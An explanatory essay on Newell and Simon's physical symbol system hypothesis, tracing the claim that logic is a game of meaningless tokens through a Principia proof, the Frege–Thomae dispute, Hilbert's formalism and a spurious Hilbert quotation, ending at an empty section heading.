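# Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis and the claim that logic is a game of meaningless tokens

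## Formal systems and three claims about them

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University were among the founders of artificial intelligence and of the computer modelling of human thought. The Association for Computing Machinery gave them its Turing Award jointly in October 1975. Their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, was about physical symbol systems, which are, roughly, machines that store and transform expressions built from symbols that stand for things. They proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

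The lecture also contains a short history of how scientists came to understand symbols, starting with the formal logic developed by Gottlob Frege, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Newell and Simon reported that, in the view that grew out of this work, logic and all of mathematics with it "was a game played with meaningless tokens according to certain purely syntactic rules." They used the past tense because they were describing one stage in a longer development, and they held that the symbols in their own hypothesis do designate objects. Quoted alone, the sentence can be mistaken for a claim about how to check a proof, a claim about how reasoning works, or the much bolder claim that mathematics is not about anything.

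A proof from *Principia Mathematica* (Whitehead and Russell, 1910), the book that Newell and Simon had in mind, helps to tell these apart. Whitehead and Russell set out to deduce mathematics from a few logical assumptions, and they numbered every proposition. Proposition 2.01 has a very short proof.

### The proof as a game

A formal system has four parts: a set of symbols, rules for forming expressions from them, some starting expressions (axioms), and rules for deriving new expressions from old ones. For now, the symbols below are only marks without assigned meanings.

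The tokens are letters (A, B, p, q and so on), the marks ~, ∨ and ⊃, and brackets. A single letter is an expression. Writing ~ in front of an expression gives another expression, and so does writing ∨ or ⊃ between two expressions and putting brackets around the result. Only strings formed by these rules are expressions, so (A ∨ ~B) is one and "∨ A ~ )" is not. Writers usually drop the outermost brackets.

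*Principia* has five axioms of the kind that matter here, and this proof needs only one of them: (A ∨ A) ⊃ A. A player may then make these moves:

- **Substitution.** Choose a letter and write the same expression in place of every token of it. A token is one particular occurrence of a symbol, so the axiom contains a single symbol A and three tokens of it.
- **Definition.** Wherever ~X ∨ Y stands, with any expressions for X and Y, write X ⊃ Y, or the other way round.
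- **Detachment.** Given a line X and a line X ⊃ Y, write Y as a new line. Proposition 2.01 does not need this move, but most longer proofs do.

The whole game takes four lines.

| Line | Expression | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A ∨ A) ⊃ A | axiom |
| 2 | (~A ∨ ~A) ⊃ ~A | substitute ~A for A in line 1 |
| 3 | (A ⊃ ~A) ⊃ ~A | apply the definition inside the brackets of line 2 |
| 4 | (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p | substitute p for A in line 3 |

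The step to line 3 uses the definition, which applies to a ~ followed by an expression X, a ∨ and an expression Y. In ~A ∨ ~A, the player matches the first ~ to the ~ in the definition, then takes the first A as X and the whole of the second ~A as Y. The result is A ⊃ ~A. A player can see that the tokens match the definition without knowing what they are for.

An illegal move is just as easy to detect. Suppose someone substitutes ~A for the first two tokens of A in the axiom but forgets the third, which gives (~A ∨ ~A) ⊃ A. This is illegal because the rule requires replacing every token of A, and comparing the two lines mark by mark is enough to find the error.

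In a formal system, a proof is a sequence of expressions, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier ones by a permitted move. A theorem is the last line of a proof. All of this is syntax, because the rules refer only to the shapes and arrangement of symbols.

The rules of the game are not lines in a proof. Whitehead and Russell were firm about this, writing that inference "cannot be reduced to symbols." Someone who wrote down each rule as another premise would need a further rule to use that premise, and would keep adding premises without ever drawing a conclusion. A written proof is only a record of the moves somebody made, and a checker inspects that record.

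Whitehead and Russell did not present *Principia* as a game of this kind. Moews and Shrager (2026) observe in *Executable Archaeology* that the book relies on substitution without giving it as an explicit rule. Whitehead and Russell even argued that recognizing one proposition as an instance of another could not be turned into a general rule. Kurt Gödel later complained that the book lacked "a precise statement of the syntax of the formalism," a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principia Mathematica* (1996) quotes at length. The clean set of moves above is therefore a later tidying of *Principia*, with syntactic rules that other people completed.

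### The same marks with their meaning

Whitehead and Russell explained what their marks mean. A letter stands for a proposition, which is either true or false. ~p means that p is false. p ∨ q means that at least one of p and q is true. p ⊃ q, read "p implies q," means only that p is false or q is true.

An interpretation of a formal system assigns meanings to its symbols. For Newell and Simon, however, a system interprets an expression when it carries out the process that the expression designates. Semantics covers what symbols and expressions stand for and the conditions under which expressions are true.

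Under this interpretation, the axiom means that if either A is true or A is true, then A is true. Whitehead and Russell called it the principle of tautology. The last line means that if p implies its own falsehood, then p is false. This is a form of reductio ad absurdum, the ancient method of refuting a claim by deriving its denial from it. For example, if the claim that every statement is false were true, it would itself be one of the false statements, so it is false.

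A truth table can be used to check the last line independently of the four moves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* describes the method as listing every combination of truth and falsity for the letters, then working out the truth value of the whole expression from its smallest parts. An expression with n different letters needs 2ⁿ rows, so this one, which has a single letter, needs two.

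| p | ~p | p ⊃ ~p | (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | **true** |
| false | true | true | **true** |

In the upper row, p is true and ~p is false. An implication is false only when its front is true and its back is false, so p ⊃ ~p is false here. The whole expression is therefore true, because its front is false. In the lower row, p is false, so ~p and p ⊃ ~p are both true. The whole expression is true again, because its front and back are both true. Proposition 2.01 is therefore true whether p is true or false.

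The lower row depends on a choice about the meaning of "implies" that the four lines do not show. When p is false, p ⊃ ~p counts as true for that reason alone, but the English "if" does not always work this way. The encyclopedia's example is the claim that if Al Gore was the American president in 2004, then the president that year was a Republican. Anyone who knows that Gore was a Democrat will want to call this false, but with ⊃ in place of "if" it is true, because Gore was not president. Whitehead and Russell admitted that their meaning might look "somewhat artificial," but defended it as the most convenient one that keeps the property they needed for proofs, namely that whatever a true proposition implies is true.

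The four lines also don't identify the letters as propositions or the last line as a famous method of argument, and they contain no reason for starting from this axiom rather than another string of marks.

The game preserves truth, although none of its moves refers to truth. Line 1 is true for every choice of A. Line 2 applies the same formula to ~A, which is one of those choices. Line 3 restates line 2 in shorter notation, and line 4 changes only a letter. The theorem is therefore true because the axiom is, and logicians call a system sound if its moves always preserve truth in this way. The illegal move does not preserve truth. When A is false, the part of (~A ∨ ~A) ⊃ A before the ⊃ is true and the part after it is false, so the whole statement is false. The rule that every token of A must be replaced keeps this false statement out, even though the rule looks like a mere convention from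 inside the game.

Whitehead and Russell describe another interpretation that fits the symbols, in which the letters stand for the numbers 0 and 1. Then ~p is 1 when p is 0 and 0 when p is 1, p ∨ q is 0 only when both are 0, and p ⊃ q is 0 only when p is 1 and q is 0. Asserting a line now means stating that its value is 1. All four lines are still true, but as statements of arithmetic.

The axioms allow more than one reading of the marks, but they rule some out. If ∨ means "exactly one of the two is true" and ⊃ keeps its definition in terms of ∨, then X ⊃ Y holds when X and Y are both true or both false. A ∨ A is then always false, so the axiom fails whenever A is true. Logicians call an interpretation that makes all the axioms true a model, a term unrelated to computer models.

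### Checking, reasoning and meaning

The **checking claim** is that one can decide from shape alone whether a sequence of expressions is a proof. It holds for Proposition 2.01, since a reader who had skipped the explanations could have approved all four lines and rejected the faulty substitution. Thomas Hales, in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), uses this standard to define a formal proof as one that has been checked at the level of the primitive rules, all the way back to the axioms. Computers now do this checking routinely. The Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem pm2.01* (1993), an entry in an online library of computer-checked proofs, gives a different proof of the same proposition from a different set of axioms. The English gloss above the symbols, that a formula is false if it implies its negation, is there for human readers and plays no part in the check.

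The **reasoning claim** is that people or machines find proofs, and reason well, by operating on shape alone. The four lines do not establish it. The proof depends on substituting ~A in line 2, but the rules equally allow B, A ∨ A, ~~~A and endlessly many other formulas, with no guidance on which to choose. Someone who knows what the symbols mean can work out the choice. The target concerns a proposition that implies its own falsehood. Since "p implies q" means "p is false or q is true," the first half of the target means "p is false or p is false," and the axiom already deals with a repeated alternative. A machine can instead find the proof by matching patterns, as the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, did. This supports the reasoning claim, but only a little, because it concerns one short theorem and a program built for theorems of that type.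 The check also doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so the lines would still pass if everyone who ever proved 2.01 had done so by thinking about truth and falsehood.

Whitehead and Russell took a middle position on reasoning. They thought that a good notation "aids the intuition" where a subject is too abstract to imagine, because familiar arrangements of symbols come to represent familiar arrangements of ideas. On this account, people rely heavily on the shapes of symbols when they reason, and can do so because the shapes stand for something.

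The **no-meaning claim**, which philosophers call game formalism, is that mathematics has no content beyond the rules for its signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011) describes a careful version, which would specify the expressions and which arrangements of them are proofs, then count a string as correct if the system proves it. On this version, "no further issue of truth need arise." For example, the string 3 + 1 = 0 is correct in a system for arithmetic modulo 4, where counting starts again at 0 after 3, because the system proves it.

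The example shows that game formalism needs a separate argument that the marks are meaningless, because the checker could ignore what they meant even though they had a meaning. Similarly, a typesetter who knows no Greek can copy a page of Plato that has a meaning without making a mistake. The example does not refute game formalism, since a game formalist can accept everything in the truth table and regard it as an optional extra.

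Whitehead and Russell did not hold the no-meaning claim. They wrote *Principia* to defend logicism, the thesis that mathematics is in some sense reducible to logic. They put a special sign in front of each proposition they asserted, and explained that if such a proposition was false, the book was in error. A legal position in chess cannot be an error in this sense. Whitehead and Russell also thought that earlier writers had paid too much attention to symbolic logic as a mere calculus. They argued that every other reading of the marks depends on the logical one, because even someone who reads them as numbers has to deduce consequences from the rules. This is good evidence of what they meant in 1910, but they could have been wrong about whether mathematics in general has content.

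The three claims need different evidence. Theorems about what a mechanical procedure can decide and experience with long proofs both bear on the checking claim. *Mathematics and language* (2015) points out that the three volumes of formal mathematics in *Principia* never got past elementary arithmetic, which makes a good case that mathematics can be formalized in principle but not that it can be done in practice. The practical evidence came later from proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024), proof assistants have now entered mainstream mathematics.

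Evidence for or against the reasoning claim has to come from studying reasoners, through records of people thinking aloud, experiments, mathematicians' accounts of their own work, and the successes and failures of programs and neural networks. We can learn from documents who believed the no-meaning claim, but only philosophical argument can settle whether it is right, such as argument over why a mere game should be so useful for counting and physics. Checking more proofs would not help, because a proof passes or fails in the same way whether or not its marks mean anything.

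## How mathematics came to be compared with a game

Critics of formal arithmetic seem to have been the first to compare it with a game. Lawrence (2023), in *Frege, Thomae, and Formalism*, traces the comparison to German disputes of the 1880s over what numbers are. In 1882 the mathematician Paul du Bois-Reymond complained that some of his colleagues treated numbers as figures to play with rather than as signs for actual magnitudes. The earliest explicit comparison with the rules of chess that Lawrence has found is Frege's, from 1885, which was also meant as a criticism. Johannes Thomae, Frege's colleague at the University of Jena for more than twenty years, then used the chess comparison to defend formal arithmetic.

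### Heine and Thomae

The dispute grew out of the problem of how to define irrational numbers. An irrational number such as π is not a fraction, and its decimals never end or settle into a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had usually thought of such numbers as lengths, but by the 1870s many wanted to build them out of fractions alone, without geometry. The sequence 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on approximates π as closely as anyone likes, but defining π as the limit of this sequence would be circular. No fraction is the limit, so the definition would have to assume that π already exists.

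Eduard Heine, who had taught Thomae at Halle, published a way round this in 1872. He took what he called the purely formal standpoint and gave the name "numbers" to certain tangible signs, so that nobody could doubt that they existed. His sign for an irrational number was the sequence itself, in square brackets. Thomae used nearly the same construction in a textbook of 1880, which he revised in 1898. He began with sequences of fractions whose terms eventually stay as close together as one likes, and he added two of them term by term:

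(a₁; a₂; a₃; …) + (b₁; b₂; b₃; …) = (a₁ + b₁; a₂ + b₂; a₃ + b₃; …)

Two sequences count as equal if the differences between their corresponding terms shrink towards zero. For example, 0.9; 0.99; 0.999; … equals 1; 1; 1; … because the differences are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Thomae defined the other operations in a similar way and showed that the usual laws of arithmetic still held. He concluded that the signs for these sequences could count as numbers too. Someone calculating with these signs can then ignore the sequences.

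Thomae used chess to explain this kind of forgetting. Detlefsen (2005) translates the main passage in *Re. alleged quote by Hilbert*, a message to an email list on the foundations of mathematics. Thomae wrote that arithmetic, for the formalist, is a game with signs that one may call empty, because "in the calculating game" they have no content beyond what the rules of combination give them. A chess player treats the pieces in the same way. Thomae thought this standpoint had the advantage that it "rids us of all metaphysical difficulties."

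Thomae also limited the comparison with chess. He wrote that the rules of arithmetic, unlike the arbitrary rules of chess, allow numbers to contribute to our knowledge of nature. He added that a number sometimes has more than a formal meaning even within arithmetic, as in the sentence "this equation is of degree three." He knew of the complaint that this view reduced calculation to an unworthy game, and answered that he was happy to give up looking for the worthiness of numbers.

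### Frege's objections

Frege attacked Heine and Thomae in sections 86 to 137 of the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic, 1903). He contrasted their "formal" arithmetic with "meaningful" arithmetic, in which numerals designate numbers and equations express thoughts. By a thought he meant something that can be true or false, not an event in a person's mind.

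Frege mainly objected that rules cannot give a sign this kind of content. An astronomer who writes the symbol for Jupiter wants to discuss the planet, not the symbol. The black king in chess does not designate anything the way the name "Sirius" designates a star. Chess has rules for moving the king, but Frege could find no content that these rules gave the piece.

Frege argued that without that content, the rules of arithmetic become arbitrary. In meaningful arithmetic, we may replace 3 + 5 with 8 because both expressions designate the same number. In the game, a lawgiver could just as well let players replace 3 − 5 with 2, as they already do with 5 − 3, provided that the rules do not conflict. Frege also showed how a player might reach 3 = 4. Suppose that multiplying and then dividing by the same number always gives back the original number. Then (3 × 0) ÷ 0 may become 3. Since 3 × 0 may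 become 0, the player can write 0 ÷ 0 = 3. The same moves starting from 4 give 0 ÷ 0 = 4, so 3 = 4. Anyone who thinks about numbers will reject this as false, but in the game it is only another arrangement of figures until somebody forbids it, and the formalist can give no reason for forbidding it.

Frege thought that inference also needed truth. A rule of inference has to lead from true sentences to true sentences, and we can find out whether it does only after giving the signs a reference. A chess move is not an inference because no position in chess is true or false. But Frege conceded that his own logic could be played as a game. He imagined giving a person his axioms and definitions as starting positions, explaining the permitted transformations, and asking for a certain theorem. The person might find the same proof that Frege had found without knowing what any sign meant. Frege therefore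 accepted the checking claim, and also that a person could discover a proof from shapes alone. But he expected that refusing to interpret the signs would make the problem "much harder." His only evidence was his own experience, although the choice of ~A in the proof of Proposition 2.01 is a small example in his favour.

Later philosophers have discussed Frege's objection about application more than his others. Frege wrote that nobody can apply a position in chess, because it expresses no thought, and that applicability alone "elevates arithmetic from a game to the rank of a science." Thomae had mentioned that arithmetic is useful but put the explanation outside arithmetic. Frege replied that geometers, physicists and astronomers would decline to provide it. The same ratio can hold between lengths, periods of time or masses, so the explanation has to be more general than any one of those sciences.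 A physicist might also take a formula from the game and wrongly assume that somebody had shown it to be true. Many readers have seen in this objection an early form of the indispensability argument, which the American philosopher W. V. Quine later championed. That argument holds, roughly, that we should believe in numbers because science cannot do without them. *Frege, Indispensability, and the Compatibilist Heresy* (2015) disputes that reading but grants that Frege's argument makes suitable versions of the indispensability argument easier to accept.

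Finally, Frege distinguished a game from the theory of the game. There are theorems about chess, such as the fact that a bishop on a white square can never reach a black one, but they are not part of the game itself. Thomae had stated his rules as formulas, for instance a + a′ = a′ + a. If this formula is a position in the game, it expresses nothing and so cannot state a rule, but if it states a rule, it has a meaning and belongs to the theory. Thomae used the same marks in both roles without noticing, and Frege suggested writing the theory in ordinary words to keep it separate from the game.

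Frege mixed these arguments with a good deal of mockery. If numbers are tangible marks, he wrote, an infinite sequence of them would require an infinitely long blackboard, infinite chalk and infinite time.

### Which objections survive

Thomae replied in 1906, after his working relationship with Frege had collapsed. Landsman and Singh (2025), in *Is mathematics like a game?*, translate part of the exchange. Thomae explained that he had been looking for another purely formal creation of the human mind, and that chess had seemed to be one. He protested that calling signs empty would mislead only readers who lacked the goodwill to understand him. He added that the symbols of the arithmetical game are made up of the ten digits in the usual, familiar way. Frege objected in 1908 that a person who has yet to learn the game cannot be familiar with how its symbols are made up, so Thomae was assuming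 the arithmetic that he claimed to be founding.

Frege was right about that, but he had probably misunderstood what Thomae meant by a sign. Frege took signs to be marks in ink or chalk. Thomae's main example was an infinite decimal, which nobody could write out in full, and Lawrence argues that a sign for Thomae was a way of representing an object that keeps only its behaviour under addition, multiplication and the other operations. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant had similarly described the algebraist as working on signs by easy rules, forgetting what they stand for, and deciphering the meaning of the result at the end. On this reading, Thomae recommended setting the meaning of signs aside temporarily and never held that they had none.

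Some evidence supports Frege, since Heine did call his signs tangible. Frege also noticed that Heine and Thomae eventually let their signs designate sequences. He treated this as a departure from their doctrine, but on Lawrence's account it is consistent with what they meant all along. Lawrence's account is more convincing, at least for Thomae, because Thomae himself limited the chess comparison. On that account, the infinite blackboard is no objection to Thomae.

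We can still test Frege's arguments against a real game formalist, who does claim that the signs have no meaning. His complaint about content is weaker than it looks, because he considered only signs that designate something and signs that mean nothing. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who knew Frege's work well, later answered that the life of a sign is its use. On his view, the rules for a pawn make it a pawn, and we don't need to look for an object for it to stand for. Frege's arguments from arbitrary rules and from truth do not settle much either, because a game formalist can accept that a system containing 3 − 5 = 2 is a legitimate game, and can talk about what the rules allow instead of what is true.

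But the formalist then has to explain why people who build bridges use one of these games and not the other, so the argument from arbitrary rules raises the question of application again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names application as one of two objections from Frege that still count against a modern, rigorous game formalism. The other comes from his distinction between a game and the theory of that game. A formal system has infinitely many possible expressions and proofs, but only finitely many will ever exist as tokens. The theory of the system therefore appears to be about abstract objects, just as ordinary arithmetic does, which is awkward for people who became formalists to avoid such objects.

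### Hilbert and the formula game

Most people now associate the game view with David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the early twentieth century, though his starting point differed from Thomae's. *Foundations of Geometry* (1899) states axioms about points and lines without first explaining what they are. In September 1900 Hilbert wrote to Frege that a concept can be fixed only by its relations to other concepts, and that the axioms are its definition because they state these relations. On this approach, points and lines are any things that satisfy the axioms, one of which is that two different points lie on exactly one line. Philosophers call this implicit definition.

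This does resemble chess, where the rules determine what a bishop is. But Heck (2005) points out in *alleged quote from Hilbert* that the words "point" and "line" are not meaningless if the axioms define them. Frege saw this too. He pressed Hilbert on what sort of content a set of axioms could provide, and did not class Hilbert with Heine and Thomae.

Hilbert did agree with the formalists that a mathematical system only has to be consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction. Thomae had already required this of new numbers in 1880. Frege complained in the *Grundgesetze* that hardly anyone was trying to find a way to prove consistency, apparently because mathematicians assumed that they would notice any contradiction at once. Hilbert set out to find a method for proving it in the 1920s.

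By then he also had to answer an opponent, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a statement that something exists is meaningless unless it comes with a way of constructing the thing. Much of classical mathematics fails this test, and Brouwer warned that such mathematics would degenerate into a game.

Hilbert answered by dividing mathematical statements into two kinds. Finitary statements are about definite things that we can survey and check. For example, we can verify that 2 + 3 = 5 by writing || next to ||| and counting the strokes. Ideal statements go beyond this. One might assert, for instance, that one of the infinitely many numbers has a certain property, without limiting how far we would have to search for it. Hilbert was willing to treat ideal statements as uninterpreted strings of symbols that are useful for getting from one finitary statement to another. Scholars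 disagree about exactly where he drew the line between the two kinds.

Hilbert needed to show that this use of ideal statements was safe. His plan, which he presented in Hamburg in 1921, was to turn a whole mathematical theory, including its proofs, into formulas and rules. A formal proof is a finite arrangement of symbols, so we can reason about proofs in the same elementary way as about strokes. Hilbert hoped to show by such reasoning that no proof could end in the formula 0 ≠ 0. If a proof that used ideal statements led to 2 + 3 = 6, the system would contain a contradiction, because it includes elementary arithmetic, which refutes that result. A proof of consistency would rule this out, even for someone who saw no meaning in the ideal statements. Most logicians think that a later theorem of Kurt Gödel's showed the plan to be impossible.

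Zach (2005), in *alleged quote from Hilbert*, stresses that Hilbert was reconstructing mathematics in order to prove it consistent, not describing what mathematics really is. His plan also depends on Frege's distinction between a game and its theory. Hilbert's formalized mathematics may be a game, but his consistency proof was to be meaningful mathematics about that game. If he had held that all mathematics is meaningless, his own proof would have been worthless.

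In 1927 Hilbert took up Brouwer's insult and defended what he called the formula game. He argued that it could express the entire thought-content of mathematics in a uniform way and make the connections between its parts clear. He thought it unreasonable to demand that every formula have a meaning by itself. Physicists do not demand this of their theories, he wrote, since they derive consequences from laws by inference alone and can test only some of them by experiment.

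Hilbert then made the bolder claim that the rules of the game express "the technique of our thinking." The basic idea of his proof theory, he wrote, was to record "the rules according to which our thinking actually proceeds." This psychological claim is close to the reasoning claim. His only support was the remark that thinking runs parallel to speaking and writing, because we form statements and put them one after another. That fits a finished proof well, but it does not explain how anyone finds the proof.

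### The saying about meaningless marks

Hilbert is supposed to have called mathematics a game "played according to certain simple rules with meaningless marks on paper." Rebecca Goldstein attributed the remark to him in her book *Incompleteness*. In April 2005 the logician Martin Davis asked an email list on the foundations of mathematics whether anyone could find the source. Goldstein had taken it from a 1988 collection of mathematical quotations by John de Pillis and Nick Rose.

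Nobody on the list could find the quotation in Hilbert. Ketland (2005), in *alleged quote from Hilbert*, found almost the same words in *Mathematics: Queen and Servant of Science* (1952) by E. T. Bell, a mathematician and popular writer. Bell presented them as Hilbert's view, but without quotation marks and apparently without a reference. Zach (2005) looked at both books and, in *alleged Hilbert quote*, suggested an earlier origin, a 1926 article by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. The article describes a view on which "mathematics proper" resembles noughts and crosses, a game "played with meaningless marks on paper."

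Zach guesses that Bell drew on Ramsey, because they share the phrase about marks on paper. If he is right, the saying lost its qualifications between Ramsey and Bell. "Mathematics proper" was Hilbert's own term for the part of mathematics he wanted to formalize, as distinct from the meaningful reasoning about it. Bell wrote simply of mathematics, and called it "nothing more than" a game. The collection by de Pillis and Rose then presented Bell's summary as a quotation.

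Hilbert's critics had already made this comparison. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's who sympathized with Brouwer, wrote that under Hilbert's plan mathematics was no longer knowledge but a game of formulas comparable to chess. Hilbert himself, in 1919 lectures quoted by Detlefsen, denied that mathematics is like a game with arbitrarily invented rules and called it "a conceptual system of inner necessity." The phrase "on paper" is also doubtful, since Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays mostly did not regard their signs as physical objects.

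Davis concluded that the quotation was spurious. No search can rule out that Hilbert said such a thing in conversation, but it would have contradicted what he published and taught. Members of the list disagreed about who had held the view. Heck thought that Heine and Thomae definitely had, while Detlefsen doubted that any serious formalist had, even Thomae. Lawrence's later study supports Detlefsen about Thomae. The sentence about a game with meaningless tokens in Newell and Simon's lecture closely resembles Bell's, but the resemblance alone cannot show where they found it.

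## What Newell and Simon said in their 1975 lecture

Newell and Simon gave formal logic only one paragraph of their lecture, which they delivered in Minneapolis on October 20, 1975, and published the following March. They mainly wanted to persuade an audience of computer scientists that computer science is an empirical science. They argued that every new program is an experiment, and that researchers can learn a great deal from a few runs because they can look inside the program and see why it behaved as it did. Their two examples of discoveries were the idea of a symbol system and the finding that such systems solve problems by heuristic search, which is search guided by rules of thumb that do not guarantee success.

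Newell and Simon compared these discoveries to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease. A law of this kind is a short, general statement about what a class of things is like, and researchers fill in the details later. It can be useful even if it has exceptions. Germs do not cause every disease, but the germ theory was still valuable because doctors learned from it what kind of cause to look for. Newell and Simon similarly advised people studying intelligence to look for symbols.

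### Symbols that give access to things

Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as part of an expression. An expression consists of symbol tokens that are physically related, for example by being next to each other. A physical symbol system contains a collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. This description would also fit a machine that played the game with *Principia*'s axioms. But Newell and Simon added that the system exists in a world that includes objects other than its own expressions, and they used two more concepts to connect the expressions to that world.

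The first is designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a file's name designates the file because, given the name, a computer can delete the file, which affects it, or print it, which depends on what the file contains.

The second is interpretation, a word Newell and Simon use differently from logicians. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system carries out that process, as a computer does when someone types a program's name and the program runs.

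Newell and Simon then listed five more requirements:

1. A symbol can designate any expression whatsoever. This freedom applies only to single symbols. What a complex expression designates depends on its symbols and how they are arranged.
2. For every process that the machine can carry out, there is an expression that designates it.
3. The machine has processes for creating any expression and for changing any expression in any way.
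4. Expressions are stable, so they last until something explicitly changes or deletes them.
5. The number of expressions that the system can hold is essentially unlimited.

The list excludes many devices that pass the test for designation. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms up and switches off the heating. If we count the strip's position as an expression, it designates the temperature, because the temperature affects the thermostat's behaviour through the strip. But a thermostat cannot build new expressions, and none of its states designates the process of switching off the heating. A general-purpose computer with plenty of memory does meet the requirements, and Newell and Simon pointed out how closely physical symbol systems resemble these computers. They wanted to ask what such systems can do, and did not claim to have defined anything new.

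### The hypothesis

In their hypothesis, Newell and Simon called physical symbol systems both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. By "necessary" they meant that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system could be organized further to show general intelligence. By "general intelligent action" they meant behaviour with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can act in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

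An intelligent creature or machine that was not a physical symbol system would refute the hypothesis's claim about necessity. The claim about sufficiency is harder to refute, because a program that fails may only be badly organized, but long and repeated failure would be evidence against it.

Newell and Simon accepted that the hypothesis might be false and called it "an empirical generalization and not a theorem." They knew of no way to derive intelligence from symbols by logic alone, so they relied on the record of working programs, studies of people solving problems, and the lack of an equally specific rival theory.

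They also distinguished the hypothesis from a more familiar argument about universal machines. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given a description of it. People had often argued that if the brain obeys physical laws, a universal machine could reproduce whatever it does. Newell and Simon agreed that a physical symbol system is a universal machine, but they were making a further claim about how intelligent systems are built. If someone simulated a brain cell by cell on a computer, the computer would be a physical symbol system, but its symbols would designate brain cells. The simulation would not show that the brain itself works with symbols, which the claim about necessity requires.

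### From formal logic to LISP

Newell and Simon next traced the roots of the hypothesis to the work of Frege, Whitehead and Russell on formalizing logic. That work led to modern mathematical logic and, they wrote, "developed a characteristic view, often referred to as the 'symbol game.'" Their sentence about meaningless tokens comes next, followed by "All meaning had been purged." What remained was a mechanical system that was also permissive, because its rules limit the possible moves without picking one. Newell and Simon concluded that progress had first come "by walking away from all that seemed relevant to meaning and human symbols." They called this the stage of formal symbol manipulation.

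They saw the same attitude in information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed to study communication. Shannon's theory had nothing to do with what messages mean. Some people regretted the name "information theory" and tried, without success, to change it to "the theory of selective information."

The second stage began in the 1930s with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape of zeros and ones and a small control unit that reads the tape, writes on it and moves along it. Newell and Simon credited Turing with showing that a machine could run from a description, which they counted as half of interpretation. But they noted that neither Turing's system nor the equivalent ones of the logicians Emil Post and Alonzo Church contained, "on the surface," any idea of a symbol as something that designates. The data were only strings.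 Newell and Simon called this stage automatic formal symbol manipulation.

In the mid-1940s, engineers began to store programs in the same memory as data, so that a program could work on other programs. Turing's tape already allowed this in theory, but the early computer ENIAC had only twenty registers, too few to store a program. The stored program supplied the other half of interpretation but still lacked designation, which Newell and Simon described as "the physical relation that underlies meaning."

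Newell and Simon thought that designation arrived in 1956 with list processing, a way of organizing a computer's memory. The last stage came in 1959 and 1960, when John McCarthy created LISP, which turned lists into a formal system that did not depend on any particular machine.

### What a list adds

For example, a list processor might use five memory cells to store ~A ∨ ~A, a formula that appeared in the proof of Proposition 2.01. Each cell has a numbered address and holds one item and the address of the next cell.

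| Address | Item | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ∨ | 11 |
| 11 | go to 20 | 12 |
| 12 | go to 20 | none |
| 20 | ~ | 21 |
| 21 | A | none |

A program that starts at cell 10 finds the sign ∨, which joins two formulas. Cell 11 sends it to cell 20, where it reads the first formula, ~A. It then returns to the main list at cell 12, which sends it to cell 20 again for the second formula, also ~A.

If the program replaces A with B in cell 21, the whole formula becomes ~B ∨ ~B, even though the main list has not changed. The number 20 therefore meets both parts of the test for designation. The program can use it to change the short list, and what the program reads in the main list depends on what the short list contains.

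On a Turing machine's tape, the same formula might be a row of marks, ~A ∨ ~A. To make the same change, the machine would have to find and overwrite both tokens of A, because none of the marks points to another location.

Lists can also grow while a program runs. To add an item, the program writes it into any free cell and changes one address, without moving the rest. Newell and Simon valued this as much as designation, because people had thought of a computer's memory as having a fixed structure. They recalled that colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data. They answered that none did, because each symbol designated another symbol structure. In the example, even A could be the address of another list, perhaps one recording where else the letter occurs.

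Newell and Simon admitted that programmers had already been using all the ingredients of list processing. Computers used addresses to find things long before 1956, and on some machines each instruction contained the address of the next. A Turing machine can also be programmed to treat one stretch of its tape as directions to another. List processing therefore did not expand what computers could compute, but it gave programmers a new way to think about memory, in which a symbol's main function was to point to something else.

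### Problems with the history

The lecture's history is less reliable on logic than on computers. Frege had attacked the view that arithmetic is a game with empty signs, and Whitehead and Russell explained what their symbols meant. Newell and Simon wrote that the game view developed out of a shared effort, so they did not quite attribute it to any of the three. Their account is still doubtful, because critics were comparing formal arithmetic with a game in the 1880s, and Thomae's version of the view came from work on irrational numbers, not from formal logic.

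Hilbert fits the paragraph better. Newell and Simon described the symbol game as a system "about which various things could be proved," and Hilbert's plan aimed to prove things about formal systems. But they never mentioned him and cited no source for the game view. They were also inconsistent about where the hypothesis began: they placed its roots in formal logic, but a page later they credited Turing with the first step in the chain.

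More seriously, Newell and Simon were wrong to suggest that logicians threw designation away and that it later came back. The signs in Frege's logic designated things all along, but they did so for Frege and his readers. An address in a list gives the machine itself access to what is stored there, with no reader involved. List processing supplied this second relation, which no earlier logician had tried to provide. Newell and Simon were right that a computer can use the symbols it contains in a way that a book cannot use its printed marks.

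It may also matter that Newell and Simon played a leading part in the history they described. The citation for their award called them "apparently the inventors of list processing," so the step they considered decisive was largely their own. This does not make their account wrong, and they called the earlier steps essential.

These mistakes don't weaken the hypothesis, because Newell and Simon never offered the history as evidence for it. But the mistakes make the famous sentence a poor source for what Frege, Whitehead and Russell believed.

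### Whether the game view motivated the hypothesis

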